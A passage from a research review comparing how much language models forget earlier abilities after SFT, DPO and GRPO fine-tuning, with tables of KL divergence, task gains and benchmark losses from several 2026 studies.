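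These findings are compatible with the log-ratio in DPO protecting against forgetting. Chen and colleagues showed that a penalty is mostly unnecessary when training uses fresh samples, which leaves open whether a constraint would help on fixed data. The findings agree less about reinforcement learning itself. When Lin and Han trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, its IFEval score fell by 1.8 points and its Connect4 score by 3.2, so it forgot something. It also learned much more mathematics than the SPoT model, gaining 14.3 points on the AIME 2024 competition compared with 6.0.

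Chen and colleagues doubt that KL divergence fully explains forgetting. For two of their models, they compared the forward KL on the new task with the average loss on other tasks. Each entry in the table gives the KL first and then the loss in percentage points, with negative losses meaning an improvement:

| Model and method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, SFT on own responses | 52.4 / 6.9 | 39.3 / 34.6 | 796.7 / 25.3 |
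| Llama 1B, SFT on a larger model's responses | 61.1 / 26.2 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 1254.7 / 24.2 |
| Llama 1B, GRPO | 2.6 / 1.6 | 4.1 / 0.3 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SFT on own responses | 25.0 / 3.0 | 3.0 / 14.0 | 896.1 / 19.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SFT on a larger model's responses | 47.8 / 6.2 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 846.6 / 29.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 1.5 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

The correlation across all 18 entries is 0.52, so a linear fit on the KL explains only about 27% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues found 71%, but much of the difference comes from combining the tasks. Countdown produced far larger KL values than MMLU did, even with GRPO. Within a single task, the correlations are 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown.

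With only six entries per task, those correlations mostly reflect the large gap between GRPO and SFT. KL does not predict the smaller differences well. In four of the six comparisons between the two kinds of SFT, the model with the larger KL forgot less. A KL limit that worked for one task could also be far too loose for another. Qwen lost 14 points after an MMLU run with a KL of 3.0, but only 0.9 points after a Countdown run with a KL of 34.9.

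### Supervised fine-tuning with smaller steps

In November 2026, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, challenged the assumption that SFT has to forget. They repeated some of Chen and colleagues' experiments and added SFT runs with lower learning rates and smaller batches. The table shows the gain on the new task and then the average change on other tasks, in percentage points:

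| Model and new task | SFT, comparison settings | SFT, lower rate and smaller batch | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

On MMLU, SFT improved the larger model as much as GRPO did without causing forgetting, even though SFT trained on fixed responses from another model and its loss did not include a reference model. In the smaller model, GRPO still forgot less than SFT.

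This conflicts with the finding of Chen and colleagues that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but could not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more epochs. Joshi and colleagues also reduced the batch size, which gives the model more updates per epoch. The original settings are somewhat uncertain, because Joshi and colleagues took a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ for the 8B model from the published training script, while the appendix of *Retaining by Doing* gives $5\times10^{-6}$.

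The result makes it harder to dismiss the unequal learning rates in Lin and Han's experiment. Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on tool use in two SFT runs, which reached 67.4% and 66.3% on the new task. The first run used five times the learning rate and four times the batch size of the second. Its IFEval score fell from 73.3% to 40.1%, while the second's fell only to 69.9%. A difference in step size can thus cause a much larger gap than the one between SFT+ and Reward-SFT. But the SFT+ rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ was already low by the standards of these experiments, so it may not account for all of SFT+'s loss.

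Joshi and colleagues also found that severe forgetting began early in training, and concluded that fewer epochs would not have prevented it. If the same holds in Lin and Han's setting, a weight that fades only after many updates would come too late to help, and retention would more likely come from small early steps than from saturation. However, the steady decline in IFEval scores under SFT+ suggests otherwise, because stopping early could have limited it.

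Smaller steps did not always let SFT match an on-policy distillation method, which trains the model on its own responses with guidance from a copy that has seen the demonstration. On questions from the US bar examination, the SFT settings with the best combined result gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 on other tasks, while the distillation method gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Joshi and colleagues did not test DPO, but they suggest tuning it for gain and retention together in the same way.

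### DPO compared with supervised fine-tuning

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison of DPO and SFT. They trained seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical data mixed with general data. They measured forgetting with 28 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, default behaviour, and following formats and instructions.

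On average, SFT worsened the scores by 12.66% relative to the original models, and DPO worsened them by 2.43%. The SFT learning rate was five times DPO's, because Thede and colleagues had chosen the rates to give similar performance in the legal and medical domains. They ran a second comparison with the same learning rate, batch size, number of examples and mix of domains for both methods. In that comparison, DPO worsened the scores by an average of 2.71%, almost the same as before.

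This is the strongest evidence that DPO forgets less than SFT in practice. DPO retained more in both the main comparison, which aimed for similar learning, and the second, which used equal settings. However, neither comparison did both, and equal settings can still produce different gains on the new task.

Thede and colleagues suggest that the reference model's implicit constraint is the likely reason. Their experiments do not test this, because they did not run DPO without a reference or compare the models' KL divergence. Even when the settings match, SFT also learns to imitate complete responses, while DPO learns which of two responses to favour, and the shift between two similar responses can be small. The listed DPO settings also add a supervised term to the loss, with a weight of 0.2.

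In a smaller set of runs on the legal data, GRPO forgot about as much as DPO on average. In some models, GRPO did more damage than DPO to the ability to follow formats and instructions.

DPO's average loss was low, but some of its losses were larger. Multilingual scores fell by about 9% in the worst cases, and the rate at which the Llama models refused unsafe requests fell by 7.1% in relative terms. Razin and colleagues had earlier found a much larger fall in refusals when they trained models on pairs of similar refusals.

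*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) also reports better retention with DPO. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the original model scored 94.0%, the DPO model 94.2% and the SFT model 87.6%. But DPO used a tenth of SFT's learning rate and about a fortieth as many training examples, and the paper treats the difference as only suggestive.

DPO can restore abilities that earlier fine-tuning has damaged. After SFT on legal data, the Llama models in *CapTrack* covered 14.1% less of the relevant information in their answers than the original models. After a further round of DPO, they covered 4.8% more than the originals. This recovery could have happened because the preference data favoured fuller answers.

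The reference model may also have contributed, because Thede and colleagues used the original model as the reference but started DPO from the SFT model. If SFT had lowered the log-odds of a preferred answer over the rejected one, that pair's margin would start below zero, and the pair would start with more weight than one SFT had left unchanged. DPO would then give the most weight to the preferences SFT had damaged most, but only for the prompts and responses in its training pairs.
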